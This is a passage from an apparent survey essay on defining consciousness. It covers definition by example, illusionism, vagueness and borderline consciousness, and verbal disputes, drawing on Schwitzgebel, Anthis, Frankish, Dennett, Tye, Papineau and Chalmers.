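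He then gives cases that do not count. Nobody experiences the growth of their fingernails, the absorption of fat in their gut or the release of growth hormone in their brain. Other cases are mental. People do not normally experience their knowledge that six times four is twenty-four, or a settled intention to stop for lunch at 11:45, until the question comes up. The early stages of hearing do not count, and neither does a picture that appears for a few milliseconds before another covers it, even if it affects what the person does later. People do not see the world behind their heads, feel the smoothness of a desk they are not touching, or have other people's thoughts. Most of us also suppose that dreamless sleep contains no experience at all.

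Schwitzgebel says that phenomenal consciousness is "the most folk psychologically obvious thing or feature" that the positive cases have and the negative ones lack. Folk psychology is people's everyday, untrained understanding of minds. Other features would fit the cases too. The positive cases are all conscious states that occur within thirty miles of the Earth's surface, and perhaps they all involve information available to some central system in the brain. He means neither feature, because neither is what an ordinary reader would think of first.

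Schwitzgebel compares defining consciousness by example with the way people learn other words. Someone who hears that furniture includes tables, chairs, desks and lamps, but not pictures, doors, sinks or vacuum cleaners, will probably guess that a dresser counts and a ballpoint pen does not, though few people could analyse the concept. A child who sees rectangles on the left of a page and other shapes on the right, all in blue ink, doesn't conclude that rectangles have to be blue or on the left. Someone whose language has no word for pink can learn it from pink shirts, ham and cherry blossom, with reds and oranges for contrast, without first needing a theory of colour. Block, John Searle and David Chalmers had all used examples to introduce consciousness before him, but Schwitzgebel thinks they gave too few negative cases and that their positive cases were either vague or needlessly disputable.

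The definition must also leave room for wondering, which he calls the "wonderfulness condition". A reader should be able to ask whether a snail is conscious, or how consciousness relates to processes in the brain, without finding the answer in the definition. If "conscious" meant "sensitive to stimuli", snails would be conscious by definition, and if it meant "able to report one's own states", they would not be. The wondering can be temporary. Someone can wonder where the curve y = x² − 2x + 2 crosses the x-axis until they notice that the expression equals (x − 1)² + 1, which is never less than 1, so the curve doesn't cross the axis.

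For the same reason, Schwitzgebel leaves out cases that researchers dispute. Some think that people constantly feel their feet in their shoes, and others that they do so only when they attend to them, so he uses the feeling as neither a positive nor a negative example. He does not say whether consciousness always includes some awareness of oneself. He also leaves out properties that philosophers have often attributed to experience, such as being private, impossible to put into words, known without error or beyond physical explanation. His best guess is that none of these is true of all experiences, but he omits them because readers who doubted one might then doubt or misunderstand the whole definition.

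Schwitzgebel's definition by example still requires some assumptions. A single obvious category must fit the examples, and that category must not be empty or a hodgepodge. In the comments on the blog post, Josh Weisberg asked whether people might discover that sensations, images and emotions have no single property in common. Schwitzgebel replied that this would surprise him but that he would not rule it out.

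### Do the examples pick out one thing?

Pointing is easy to misunderstand. In *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, Brown and Papineau imagine someone who shows a listener a shoe and says "that". The listener cannot tell whether the speaker means this object, this type of shoe, shoes in general or leather. Schwitzgebel's varied examples remove much of the uncertainty, as adding a canvas shoe and a leather bag would for the listener. They cannot remove all of it, so he relies on people's minds working alike to resolve what remains.

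Anthis (2022), in *Consciousness Semanticism*, doubts that more examples would help define consciousness. He imagines showing someone a sheet of circles, triangles and squiggly lines, pointing to one shape and saying "That is a baltad", a word he has just made up. The other person could not sort the remaining shapes into baltads and non-baltads. If Anthis had no rule in mind, he says, any number of extra examples would not help, because there would be no rule to discover. The other person could train a program to guess how a human would probably continue the series, but no fact would make its guesses correct. He thinks "consciousness" is in the same position, because each of us can point to our own case but nobody has a hidden definition that settles which other beings are conscious.

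One reply is that people sort new cases of furniture or pink in much the same way, although nobody has a hidden definition of either. The word "baltad" is hard to learn because a single shape doesn't show the learner which features matter. If Anthis had pointed to twenty different triangles as baltads and twenty other shapes as not baltads, people would have learned the word whether or not he had a rule in mind.

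The things a word refers to can also share a property that no speaker knows about. People named gold long before anyone had heard of atomic numbers. Anthis says that people could find out whether a lump of ore was gold only after they had decided what gold is. He has a point, especially about stars, since astronomers chose to narrow a word that had covered every small bright thing in the sky. But chemists' definition of gold was not arbitrary, because gold atoms share a structure that explains how the metal behaves. If the clear cases of consciousness share something similar, researchers could find it and then look for it in unclear cases. Whether they do is an empirical question that the baltad example does not settle. Anthis's main argument against consciousness is that the word is vague, which is a separate issue from how people learn it.

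Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, objects to the word "phenomenal". Mathematicians and physicists define their technical terms explicitly, whereas philosophers explain "phenomenal" as "qualitative", "feely" or "what-it's-like", and he thinks this circle of terms is too small for an outsider to learn anything from it. Ordinary speech doesn't help much, since a singer who claims to know what being in love is like gives little sign of ascribing a special kind of property to a mental state. Looking inward and saying "properties like that" doesn't help either. Mandik borrows Wittgenstein's example in which everyone has a box, calls whatever is in it a beetle, and can't look into anyone else's box. The boxes might all contain different things, or nothing.

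Mandik therefore recommends "qualia quietism", which means neither affirming nor denying that there are phenomenal properties. He accepts the words "conscious" and "experience" when people explain them by what the mind does. Frankish replies to Mandik, Schwitzgebel and others in *Not Disillusioned* (2016). He argues that people learn what "phenomenal" means from familiar exercises, such as thinking of how coffee smells, asking where the colour of an after-image is, and imagining someone who sees colours inverted. Children come up with some of these by themselves. Frankish doubts that the resulting idea is fully coherent, but he thinks it has enough content for him to deny that anything fits it.

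Mandik's complaint about the word "phenomenal" does little damage to Schwitzgebel's definition, which would work just as well without the word. Wittgenstein's beetle problem is harder to answer, because readers have to check the examples against their own experience. But people who cannot compare their experiences directly can still compare how they sort cases, and someone who put fingernail growth in the same category as toothache would soon stand out.

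Schwitzgebel thus makes a claim about how ordinary people sort mental states, and the evidence is mixed. The robot studies suggest that people may not group seeing red with feeling pain as readily as he expects, though they might answer differently when attending to their own minds, as his readers have to. A direct test would be to show people his examples and ask them to sort new cases, such as the sense of balance.

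François Kammerer, a philosopher who defends illusionism, raised a subtler objection under the blog post. When people notice what their experiences have in common, either they represent the common feature as being a certain way, or their brains merely attach the same label to all the experiences. If it is only a label, they have no real grasp of consciousness. If they represent the feature as being a certain way, they may be bringing in a theory without realising it, and Kammerer thinks they are. He can't make sense of something that seems exactly like pain to the person who has it and yet is not pain, and he suspects everyone's idea of experience includes this guarantee against error. He also thinks this guarantee conflicts with physicalism, the view that everything is physical.

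Schwitzgebel agreed that people have some implicit grasp of what experiences share, but denied that they need to know its nature to point to it. Ancient observers had many false beliefs about the stars, and mistook some planets for stars, but they were still talking about stars. A word can therefore refer to something even when its users have false beliefs about it, unless one of those false beliefs is part of what the word means. The argument over whether qualia exist is largely about which beliefs are part of the meaning of "qualia".

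### Dennett's argument against qualia

Daniel Dennett's "Quining Qualia" (1988) is the best-known argument that qualia do not exist. To "quine", a joke verb made from the name of his teacher W. V. Quine, is to firmly deny the existence of something real. Irvine and Sprevak (2018) set out the argument in detail in *Eliminativism about consciousness*. As Dennett understood the term, qualia have four properties besides their feel: they cannot be put into words; they are intrinsic, meaning that they do not depend on how a person evaluates or classifies them; they are private, so nobody can compare theirs with another person's; and people know their own qualia directly. Dennett argued that nothing has all these properties.

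Someone who drinks wine for the first time may dislike it and be unable to tell one wine from another. Years later the same wine tastes different to them, and the taste seems inseparable from their enjoyment and their skill at telling wines apart. If it is inseparable from them, the taste is not intrinsic. Direct knowledge of qualia is also in doubt. When a person comes to like strong red wine as they get older, perhaps their sense organs have changed so that the wine tastes different, or perhaps it tastes the same and they have come to like the taste. Dennett thought they could not tell which by introspection, though it ought to be easy if they knew their qualia directly.

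Dennett accepted that experiences are private and hard to put into words, but only in a mild sense. Irvine and Sprevak illustrate this with two AI systems that learn to classify colours by themselves. Their "blue" states differ slightly because slightly different ranges of hue trigger them. Each system's states are private to some degree, but in a way that researchers could investigate. On Dennett's view, people's experiences are private in the same unmysterious way.

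Many philosophers replied that qualia don't need any of the four properties. Michael Tye, for example, thinks it very hard to deny that there are qualia in a broad sense, but calls intrinsic, nonrepresentational ones "a philosophical myth". Frankish calls qualia as Dennett described them "classic qualia", and those with only a felt character "diet qualia". Dennett's argument doesn't apply to diet qualia, but Frankish doubts that the diet version has any content of its own. Without the four properties, its defenders have almost nothing to describe qualia by, so they have to rely on examples.

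Irvine and Sprevak rebuilt the argument to work against diet qualia. They imagine that a surgeon operates on Lara while she is asleep. When she wakes, things she remembers looking blue now look yellow to her, although nobody else notices any change. She cannot tell by introspection whether her qualia have changed or whether they are the same as before and the surgeon altered her memories of how things used to look.

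Even complete knowledge of her brain would not help Lara. Suppose she learns that the surgeon altered only her memory system. If the brain produces the experience of colour before it consults memory, her present experience should be unaffected, and only her memories have changed. If the brain consults memory first, the operation may have changed the experience as well. To find out which comes first, researchers would have to trust Lara's introspective reports, which are themselves in doubt. Irvine and Sprevak infer that she does not know which qualia she has. They then argue that if no method can detect which qualia she has, qualia make no detectable difference to the world, and there is no good reason to believe in them.

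Irvine and Sprevak point out two weaknesses in their own argument. It does not explain why people still seem to have qualia, and it depends on a comparison between today and yesterday. But someone who looks at green grass, grey rock and blue sky can apparently tell that the three look different without relying on memory.

The point about the present moment is serious, and it matters for definitions by example, which do not require anyone to track a particular quale from one day to the next. Lara may not know whether blue looks as it did yesterday, but she can still tell that she is experiencing colour and is not experiencing her fingernails growing. Schwitzgebel can accept all her uncertainty, since he thinks that people are often badly wrong about their experiences.

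### What illusionists deny

Frankish's case is more general than Dennett's. Illusionists hold that experiences only seem to have phenomenal properties. On this view, people do see things, get headaches and have dreams, and they learn about these states by introspection, but in a distorted form. Frankish compares introspection to seeing an object that looks, from the right angle, like a physically impossible triangle. The object exists, and people can learn to recognise others like it by their impossible appearance, but the triangle does not exist. In the same way, he thinks, people introspect complicated brain processes and mistake them for simple feelings that nothing physical could explain.

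One attraction of illusionism is that it removes the need to explain how physical matter produces something that seems to lie beyond physics. Illusionists must instead explain why people believe they have such a thing, and the philosopher Jesse Prinz doubts that this is any easier. Searle's remark that no sane person could deny the existence of feelings does not count against Frankish, who does not deny that people are in pain. Frankish denies that pain has a property of the kind philosophers ascribe to it.

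This is why Frankish could accept Schwitzgebel's definition. He had challenged his opponents to describe phenomenal consciousness in a way that a physicalist could accept and an illusionist could not. He judged that Schwitzgebel had failed, because the definition contains too little theory for an illusionist to reject. Illusionists agree that the states in the positive examples exist, that people can recognise these states in themselves, and that the states share some feature. They add only that this feature is a tendency to make people judge that the states have phenomenal properties. Frankish gave much the same answer to Martine Nida-Rümelin, who also identified experience by pointing to cases such as pain and sadness, and concluded that illusionism must be false.

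Schwitzgebel had tried to prevent this with his condition about wondering. If being conscious just meant being inclined to make such judgments, nobody could wonder whether a snail that makes no judgments is conscious, yet he does. This is a good argument about what the word means, but it doesn't show what consciousness is, since he allows that people might discover it to be something unexpected. Under the blog post, he had already agreed that conscious experience could turn out to consist of dispositions to judge.

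So the definition does not refute illusionism, but this makes it more useful to researchers. Frankish said that Schwitzgebel had done something "perhaps more important" than meet the challenge, because he had identified what theories of consciousness should explain in terms both sides could use. People who disagree about whether phenomenal properties exist can use the examples to check that they are talking about the same states.

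### A choice about a word

Brown and Papineau think that illusionists have no substantial disagreement with one group of their opponents, the "a posteriori physicalists". These physicalists hold that conscious states are brain states, and that people learn this by investigation, as they learned that water is H2O, rather than by analysing concepts. Both groups believe that everything in the concrete world is physical. Illusionists conclude that consciousness does not exist because they think it would have to be non-physical, while the physicalists think that it exists and is physical.

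Brown and Papineau compare two episodes in the history of science. Physicists once believed that heat was the flow of a fluid called caloric. When they found out that heat is a form of motion, they said that caloric did not exist, although they could have said that caloric had turned out to be motion. People also once believed that stars were fixed to revolving spheres, but when astronomers rejected the spheres, they still said that stars existed.

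According to Brown and Papineau, the earlier use of either word did not determine these outcomes. While everyone was sure that caloric was a fluid, nobody had to decide whether being a fluid was part of the word's meaning. Scientists today don't need to decide whether having a nucleus is part of the meaning of "atom", since all actual atoms have one. Similarly, when nearly everyone believed that the mind was not physical, nobody had to decide whether "conscious" meant, in part, "non-physical". The question arose only when many people came to think that everything is physical. Brown and Papineau think that people can now make the word precise in either way without making a mistake.

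Brown and Papineau's verdict applies only to people who agree about everything else. Dualists and panpsychists disagree with both groups about what the world contains, and deciding how to use a word would not settle that. Brown and Papineau also deny that their argument leaves open whether cats are conscious, because that depends on other parts of the word's meaning.

Even if neither choice is mistaken, one may be more sensible. Rosenthal and Weisberg, who also suspect that the dispute is close to verbal, ask why anyone should prefer a theory on which there is no consciousness if a workable theory can keep it. Brown and Papineau consider the Salem witch trials. If the accusers had become convinced that the women had no supernatural powers, they would surely have stopped calling them witches, because the word would have had no further use. "Consciousness" is different, because we would still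 need a common name for toothaches and dreams. Anyone who uses Schwitzgebel's definition has in effect chosen to keep the word, since he does not require conscious states to be non-physical.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks defining consciousness was never much of a problem. He told Big Think that people act as if the definition were "some great mystery", when the tricky part is finding a satisfactory theory. Schwitzgebel and Frankish largely support him, since they agree about which states they are discussing even though they disagree about whether phenomenal consciousness exists. Hoel's confidence is most justified in clear cases. Schwitzgebel's examples explain what it means to ask whether a snail feels a finger on its eyestalk, but they don't show how to find out, and Anthis would say that there is no fact to discover.

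## Does vagueness mean there is no fact about what is conscious?

Like "asleep", "bald" and "mountain" are vague words. Some men are plainly bald and others plainly are not, but nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to become bald. Counting the hairs of a man in between would not settle whether he is bald. Everest is certainly a mountain, but Anthis asks whether Mount Davidson, at 282 metres above sea level, is one. Knowing its height doesn't answer the question. Philosophers call these in-between cases borderline. A few philosophers think that even "bald" has an exact cut-off that nobody can find, but the more common view is that it has none.

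*Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness* (Chin, 2015) describes borderline conscious creatures as neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious. Creatures whose experiences are dim or muddled are easy to confuse with these, but they are conscious. Someone who has just woken up may not know where they are, but their confusion feels like something. *The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, gives the example of a shape barely visible in twilight mist. The shape is indefinite, but there is definitely something it is like to see it. A borderline case would have to come earlier in waking, when it was neither true nor false that the sleeper was having any experience.

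*Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) suggests that a snail, or a human fetus at some stage of its development, might also be such a case. People usually see a picture consciously if it lasts 200 milliseconds before another image covers it, and usually do not if it lasts 30. In between, they are often unsure whether there was a picture, and in some of those trials there may be no definite answer to whether they saw it consciously.

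### Anthis's argument

Anthis calls his view "consciousness semanticism". He separates two things that people call consciousness. Consciousness as self-reference is what a person points to when they attend to their own experience and say "this", and Anthis doesn't deny that it exists. Consciousness as a property is what people ask about when they ask whether a dog or a computer program is conscious. Anthis thinks this property does not exist. The philosopher Galen Strawson has called the denial of consciousness "the silliest claim ever made", but Anthis thinks Strawson was attacking the denial of consciousness as self-reference, which Anthis has never seen anyone deny.

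His argument has six steps, which come down to these:

1. The common definitions of consciousness, such as "something it is like to be" a creature, are imprecise. They do not sort every possible being into conscious and not conscious, even for someone who knows everything about those beings.
2. People use the word as though it were precise. The question "Is this computer program conscious?" implies that there is a correct answer.
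3. The definitions are therefore inconsistent with the way people use the word.
4. A property exists only if somebody with all the relevant knowledge and power could sort things by whether, and to what extent, they have it.
5. Nobody could sort things by a property with such an imprecise definition, so consciousness as a property does not exist.

Anthis imagines that people build a sophisticated AI and understand every detail of how it works, but still don't know what to look for to tell whether it is conscious. Many philosophers would agree, because they think the AI's experience is hidden from outsiders. Anthis answers that an all-knowing being could see past any such barrier but still couldn't answer the question, because "conscious" is too vague to determine what would count as an answer.

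He would replace the question with two others: which mental capacities a being has, and which of those capacities to count as consciousness. Scientists can find out the first, and people can then decide the second. He thinks astronomers made a similar decision when they narrowed the word "star" to balls of plasma held together by gravity, rather than discovering the answer to an old question about whether Polaris was a star.

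Anthis also compares consciousness to life. A virus can reproduce only inside a host, and whether that makes it alive depends on how one defines life. Crick and Koch noted that biologists no longer worry about this question. Biologists have broken life down into reproduction, growth, the regulation of an organism's internal state and other characteristics, and Anthis similarly breaks consciousness down into reinforcement learning, goal-directed behaviour, mood-like states, complexity and integration. He would keep the word "consciousness" for now, because no other term could serve its social function.

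### Does the argument prove too much?

Anthis accepts that, by his definition of existence, wetness, brightness and baldness do not exist either. He says people can talk usefully about wet raincoats because they treat wetness as a loose cluster of cases and don't assume that every case has an answer. He would not object if people talked about consciousness in the same way. He also tells readers who dislike his definition that they can take his question to be whether consciousness is "vaguer than we make it out to be". That is a much milder claim than saying consciousness does not exist, and many people who believe in consciousness could accept it.

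Even the stronger claim may not follow from Anthis's definition. The definition concerns the extent to which a thing has a property, so an all-knowing judge could record that a man with thinning hair is bald to some extent. Anthis also offers a weaker version, which requires only that the judge could sort the vast majority of things. Unless panpsychists are right, most things, such as stones, stars and specks of dust, are clearly not conscious, so consciousness would pass this weaker test.

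To avoid this result, Anthis needs the definitions to settle no case except the speaker's own, and he writes that a person's certainty about themselves does not settle whether "even another human" is conscious. But this is more than vagueness, because a vague word has clear cases on both sides. "Bald", for example, clearly applies to many people. If "conscious" had no clear cases other than the speaker, it would be like his invented word "baltad", and the comparisons with life and wetness would no longer fit.

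Inferring a vague property from a vague definition is also doubtful. Schwitzgebel points out that people who know a thing only by examples can be wrong about how sharp its boundaries are. People in 1500 might well have thought that gold shaded gradually into lead, and that there was a sharp line between living and lifeless things. The truth is closer to the reverse. They could not have learned this from their definitions, because it depends on how gold and living things are made.

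Anthis considers a version of this objection in which someone says that their own experience of red, or of a hand on a hot stove, is a specific thing that an all-knowing being could look for in others. He answers that one instance does not determine a category. Schwitzgebel's definition avoids this problem by giving many examples, and an all-knowing being would know what they share.

Anthis describes a discovery that he concedes would make vagueness matter little in practice. Neuroscientists might find one circuit shared by all adults who are not in a vegetative state. If they switched it off, people would say that everything was the same except that it no longer felt like anything to be them. If engineers built the circuit into an AI, it would report experiences, and no other circuit would have this effect. Anthis thinks such a discovery is extremely unlikely. He may be right, but that is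 a prediction about brains, and his argument was supposed to rest on the meaning of a word.

His claim that people talk as though consciousness had a sharp boundary is more plausible, because many do. But people can be wrong about whether a property has a sharp boundary without being wrong that it exists. In the nineteenth century, many people believed that nothing could be borderline alive, because living things contained a vital force and a thing either had it or did not. Biologists later abandoned the idea of a vital force, and most people now accept viruses as borderline cases, but nobody concluded that nothing is alive.

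So it matters which part of the history one compares with consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains the eliminativist prediction by comparing phenomenal consciousness with the vital force, which biologists dropped once they understood metabolism, cells and genes. Anthis compares consciousness with life, which biologists kept and learned to describe in more detail. Life is the closer comparison, because the vital force was a theory about why things are alive, while toothaches and dreams are what theories of consciousness are meant to explain. A belief that toothaches must involve something non-physical would correspond to the vital force.

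### From gradual change to borderline cases

So far the vagueness has been in a word. There is also an argument that consciousness itself must have borderline cases:

1. Some things are conscious and others are not.
2. What makes a thing conscious is some natural feature of its brain or organisation, such as how widely it shares information internally.
3. That feature comes in degrees, so that a series of tiny steps connects the things that are conscious to those that are not.
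4. No tiny step takes a thing from definitely not conscious to definitely conscious.
5. Some things in the series are therefore borderline cases.

Schwitzgebel accepts all of this. He supports the third premise by going through the leading theories. According to global workspace theory, a perception becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, such as memory, speech and planning. But a perception can be available to more or fewer systems, and for longer or shorter periods. Other researchers count an animal as conscious if it can learn in certain flexible ways, and flexibility also comes in degrees. He later adds, in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, that the designer of an AI system doesn't have to make information available either everywhere or nowhere.

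Somebody might reject the fourth premise because nature contains sudden changes, such as steadily cooling water freezing. *The Negative Semantic Argument* describes evidence of something similar in the human brain, where activity either reaches the threshold for "global ignition", a sudden spread across the brain, or does not. In humans, then, this kind of broadcasting may be all or nothing. The post adds that the picture changes dramatically across species.

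Schwitzgebel grants that sudden changes are common in the brain, but denies that they always occur where consciousness begins. When water freezes, many of its properties change together, but when people fall asleep or go under an anaesthetic, their brain networks do not always do so, and there are intermediate states. If consciousness switched on at an exact moment while little else changed, as a defender of a sharp line could claim, it would make hardly any difference to what people do or think, and researchers could not detect the switch. Even water takes time to freeze, so for the line to be perfectly sharp, consciousness would have to begin more abruptly than the brain processes underlying it change.

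Another way to keep a sharp line between being conscious and not being conscious is to suppose that the change is very small. Having one penny is quite different from having none, though neither is enough to buy anything. Perhaps the simplest conscious animal has a similarly minimal experience, such as a tiny grey dot in an otherwise empty visual field. Schwitzgebel asks which animal that could be. Lizards, ants and snails have complex vision, so if they see consciously at all, they presumably see more than a dot. Anyone looking for the minimal case must therefore consider simpler and simpler systems. Chalmers followed this reasoning down to the thermostat, and it led him towards panpsychism.

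Panpsychists reject the first premise because they think everything is conscious. Schwitzgebel replies that most of them still need a line somewhere. Even if every electron is conscious, they have to say whether every pair of electrons is too, and every scattered handful of particles. Eliminativists reject the premise because they think nothing is conscious, but those who accept some modest substitute for phenomenal consciousness must also decide where it begins. Anthis belongs with the eliminativists, since he denies that there is a property of consciousness for things to have or lack. He and Schwitzgebel agree that no sharp line separates conscious creatures from others, but only Schwitzgebel takes it as a fact that clear cases, such as people and dogs, are conscious.

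The argument is convincing for anyone who thinks consciousness depends on something like information sharing or learning, but it does not show where the borderline cases are or how common they are. Among humans, they could be limited to a few moments a day and a few weeks before birth, and a snail could still be either definitely conscious or definitely not.

### Tye's divided consciousness

The philosopher Michael Tye used to think that consciousness is vague, as Schwitzgebel recalls in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021). In *Vagueness and the evolution of consciousness* (2021), Tye revised part of this view. He found the argument from gradual change persuasive, but he could not conceive of a borderline case and took this as a sign that consciousness is sharp.

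Tye's solution was to split consciousness into two parts. A basic kind, which he writes as consciousness*, belongs to the fundamental particles of matter and has no content. It was present from the beginning, so there was never a moment when it appeared. The particular experiences of animals, such as seeing red, evolved gradually. An animal has them when it forms representations of the world that are ready to guide its actions. Tye therefore rejects the first premise for consciousness*, which everything has. Schwitzgebel reads him as allowing that it can be indeterminate whether an animal has the right sort of representations, and so whether it is conscious in the ordinary sense.

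The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* identifies a gap in this account. Tye needs consciousness* to pass from the particles to the animal when the animal's representations are ready to guide action, but he admits that whether they are ready can be vague. If the transfer is sharp, some animals will receive consciousness* and others won't because of a trivial difference, which is the kind of arbitrariness Tye objected to in other theories. The gap is serious because, without a sharp transfer, he has a sharp property of electrons but has not resolved the question about snails.

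### Can anyone imagine a borderline case?

Other philosophers also reject the conclusion mainly because, like Tye, they find it hard to conceive of a borderline case. People often compare consciousness to a light, which may be bright or dim but is still on when it is dim. In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon (2016) turns this into an argument. He says that every borderline case of a word has some description that would show a competent speaker why it is borderline. For example, the description "five feet ten" shows why a man is a borderline case of "tall" in a room of ordinary European men, and "earns about $200,000 a year" can do the same for "rich".

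Simon thinks no description could show that a case of consciousness is borderline. He relies on the claim that one can conceive of zombies, which in philosophy are beings physically identical to people but with no experience. Suppose a scientist describes a brain whose neurons are moving further and further apart, or a signal that only just fails to reach the rest of the brain. However detailed the description, a listener could imagine that it was true of a zombie, so it cannot show that the case is borderline. Descriptions of experience cannot show this either. A sound may fade until the listener is unsure whether they still hear it, but there could still be an exact moment when the hearing stops.

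Michael Antony had reached a similar conclusion in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). He argued that people can have a vague concept only if they can conceive of a gradual series from cases where it applies to cases where it doesn't. For baldness, they can imagine men with less and less hair. For consciousness, he argued, no property can vary in this way. If people describe the cases as having more or less of a point of view, they have already assumed that the cases are conscious. If they describe brain states, they have assumed a view of what consciousness is, which the ordinary concept leaves open.

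Simon and Antony both deny the conclusion, so they must give up a premise, most obviously the second, that consciousness depends on a natural feature of the brain. Simon presents his result as a new challenge to materialism, since it is hard to see how a sharp property could belong to a gradual natural world. Antony says that those who identify conscious states with complex physical states must accept that consciousness is vague. But he also suggests that people might develop a graded concept of consciousness as they learn more, as they did with life, which brings him close to Schwitzgebel's view.

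Schwitzgebel replies that the demand for an imaginable borderline case contradicts itself. People want to know what a borderline state would be like, but if there were something it was definitely like, it wouldn't be borderline. Someone who looked at a crowd through a filter that showed only definitely bald people would see no borderline cases of baldness, but would be wrong to conclude that there were none. He also gives the example of imaginary numbers, whose squares are negative. Nobody can picture 3i sheep, but the mathematics is consistent and physicists use it.

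The review of Tye's book makes a related point using Nagel's idea that we imagine an experience from the inside by putting ourselves into a state that resembles it. Someone who tried this with a borderline state would presumably end up in another borderline state, so the attempt could only half succeed.

These replies work. If people would find borderline consciousness unimaginable whether or not it existed, their failure to imagine it is little evidence either way. Simon's argument rests on more than a failure of imagination, but it also requires that zombies be conceivable in a strong sense and that people who have mastered the word can recognise every borderline case as one. Schwitzgebel thinks people may have an incomplete grasp of the concept. His answer leaves him without any confirmed example, so the case for borderline consciousness depends entirely on the argument from gradual change.

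### Papineau: vague concepts and definite experiences

David Papineau also thinks that some questions about consciousness have no answer, but for a different reason. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?* (2003), he imagines a "silicon doppelganger", a being organised exactly like a human but made of silicon, which says it is in pain when pricked with a pin. Researchers who want to know what pain is look for something that is present whenever people report pain and absent whenever they deny it. If they find a particular physical process in human brains, they will also have found a pattern of organisation that the process carries out, because in humans the two always occur together. The doppelganger has the pattern without the process. Asking it whether it hurts would not show which of the two is pain, since it would say yes either way.

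Papineau thinks there is no hidden answer, because people learned the concept of pain from human cases, and nothing in those cases determined whether the concept refers to the process or the pattern. He compares this to a story about an Inuit word for whale oil. When traders introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked the same, it was unsettled whether the word covered the new product, because nobody had needed to decide before. He extends the point from pain to consciousness in general.

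This vagueness concerns which of several properties the word refers to, whereas the vagueness of "bald" concerns how few hairs are enough. Papineau insists that the doppelganger "definitely feels as it does, however that is", and that it is unsettled whether this is similar enough to human cases for the human word to apply. He therefore does not need the argument from gradual change. The second premise assumes that one feature makes things conscious, and he thinks the concept is too loose to pick one out.

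Papineau warns against inferring that a question has no answer from the fact that nobody can find one, a warning that also applies to Anthis. He thinks he has a separate reason to deny that there is an answer, based on how people acquire concepts of experience. Antony concluded in *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) that this argument fails. Schwitzgebel hopes that the examples people use pick out one obvious property, which would leave no such question undecided. If someone insists that it either is or is not like something to be the doppelganger, Papineau replies that "like something to be" is no more precise than "conscious". That reply is hard to reconcile with his claim that the doppelganger definitely feels as it does, because if it feels some way, then being it already seems to be like something.

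### What scientists can do with a vague concept

A vague concept can still be useful in science. "Extraverted", "green" and "alive" are all vague, and people study personality, colour and living things without first settling every case. If consciousness is like these, there would still be a fact about whether a wide-awake person or a stone is conscious, and researchers could compare the clear cases as Baars did. But they could not assume that every question about whether something is conscious has a yes or no answer. For a few creatures and moments, a complete account of what is going on would leave no further fact about whether consciousness was present.

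People disagree about whether we constantly feel our feet in our shoes, but Schwitzgebel suggests that some experiences of this kind may be neither definitely present nor definitely absent, especially if consciousness is closely tied to attention and attention comes in degrees. A good theory would make borderline cases easier to describe. For example, if scientists knew how large a global workspace had to be for definite consciousness, and how small for definite unconsciousness, they could study the sizes in between.

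Anthis calls research that assumes consciousness is a discoverable property a wild goose chase. But he says neuroscientists can look for the brain activity that accompanies what people intuitively think of as consciousness, and for the mechanisms that make people report it. This is already much of what they do.

Papineau's kind of vagueness limits research more firmly, but mostly in non-human cases. Researchers can use people's reports to rule out some of the properties that "conscious" might refer to. Patients who take morphine sometimes say they still feel the pain but no longer mind it, which suggests that distress is not essential to pain. Papineau expects this work to keep producing surprises. But where two properties always occur together in humans, no experiment on humans can show which of them the word refers to. The choice would not affect whether a person coming round from an anaesthetic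 counts as conscious, since that person has both properties or neither, but it would decide whether the silicon doppelganger does.

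## What is left of a claim when the word "consciousness" is replaced?

Two people could know everything about what Papineau's silicon doppelganger does and how it works, and still argue about whether it is conscious. Some arguments of this sort are only about words. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) gives an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of the squirrel, then to one side, then behind it. Once people notice the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

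Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if people seem to disagree about the world only because they disagree about what a word means. He thinks questions of the form "What is X?", including "What is consciousness?", are particularly likely to cause such disputes. Asking both sides for definitions does not always help, because people often cannot define the words they use. Instead, one can remove or replace the word and see how much of the claim can still be stated.

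### Banning the word

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a version of this that he named after Taboo, a party game in which players get a partner to guess a word without saying it or several related words. He applied it to two people who disagree about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. When neither may say "sound", they find that one meant vibrations in the air and the other meant an experience of hearing, and they agree that the tree causes vibrations but no hearing. Banning a word can also expose a disagreement. Yudkowsky guessed that futurists who all expected "artificial intelligence" within thirty years would describe very different things if they couldn't use the phrase.

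Yudkowsky's rules also exclude short synonyms and newly invented substitutes. People should describe what an observer could notice and how the thing works inside.

Chalmers's "method of elimination" is more cautious. It has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word, together with any synonyms that both sides accept.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute. As a rough guide, it is part of the dispute if agreeing about the new sentence would bring them to agree about the old one.
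3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about the world, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. If there isn't, the dispute was probably verbal.

People who disagree about whether a man is a murderer can usually restate their disagreement without that word, for example as a disagreement about whether he held the knife. But if they disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, they may find that they agree about its size, its orbit and everything else astronomers know about it once they stop using the word "planet". If a restated claim contains another doubtful word, they can ban that one too.

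Chalmers has a shortcut for "What is X?" questions that he calls the subscript gambit. Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is being the ultimate source of one's choices. They drop the word "freedom" and call these freedom₁ and freedom₂. They may still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂. If they agree about everything that freedom₁ and freedom₂ do and how valuable each is, they were only arguing about which of the two to call "freedom".

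Chalmers allows one exception, which he calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language had only one moral word, "good", then banning it would make moral disagreements impossible to state, but they would still be real. The exception doesn't apply to disputes about planets or squirrels, but it may apply to disputes about consciousness.

### Did people see the letters they could not report?

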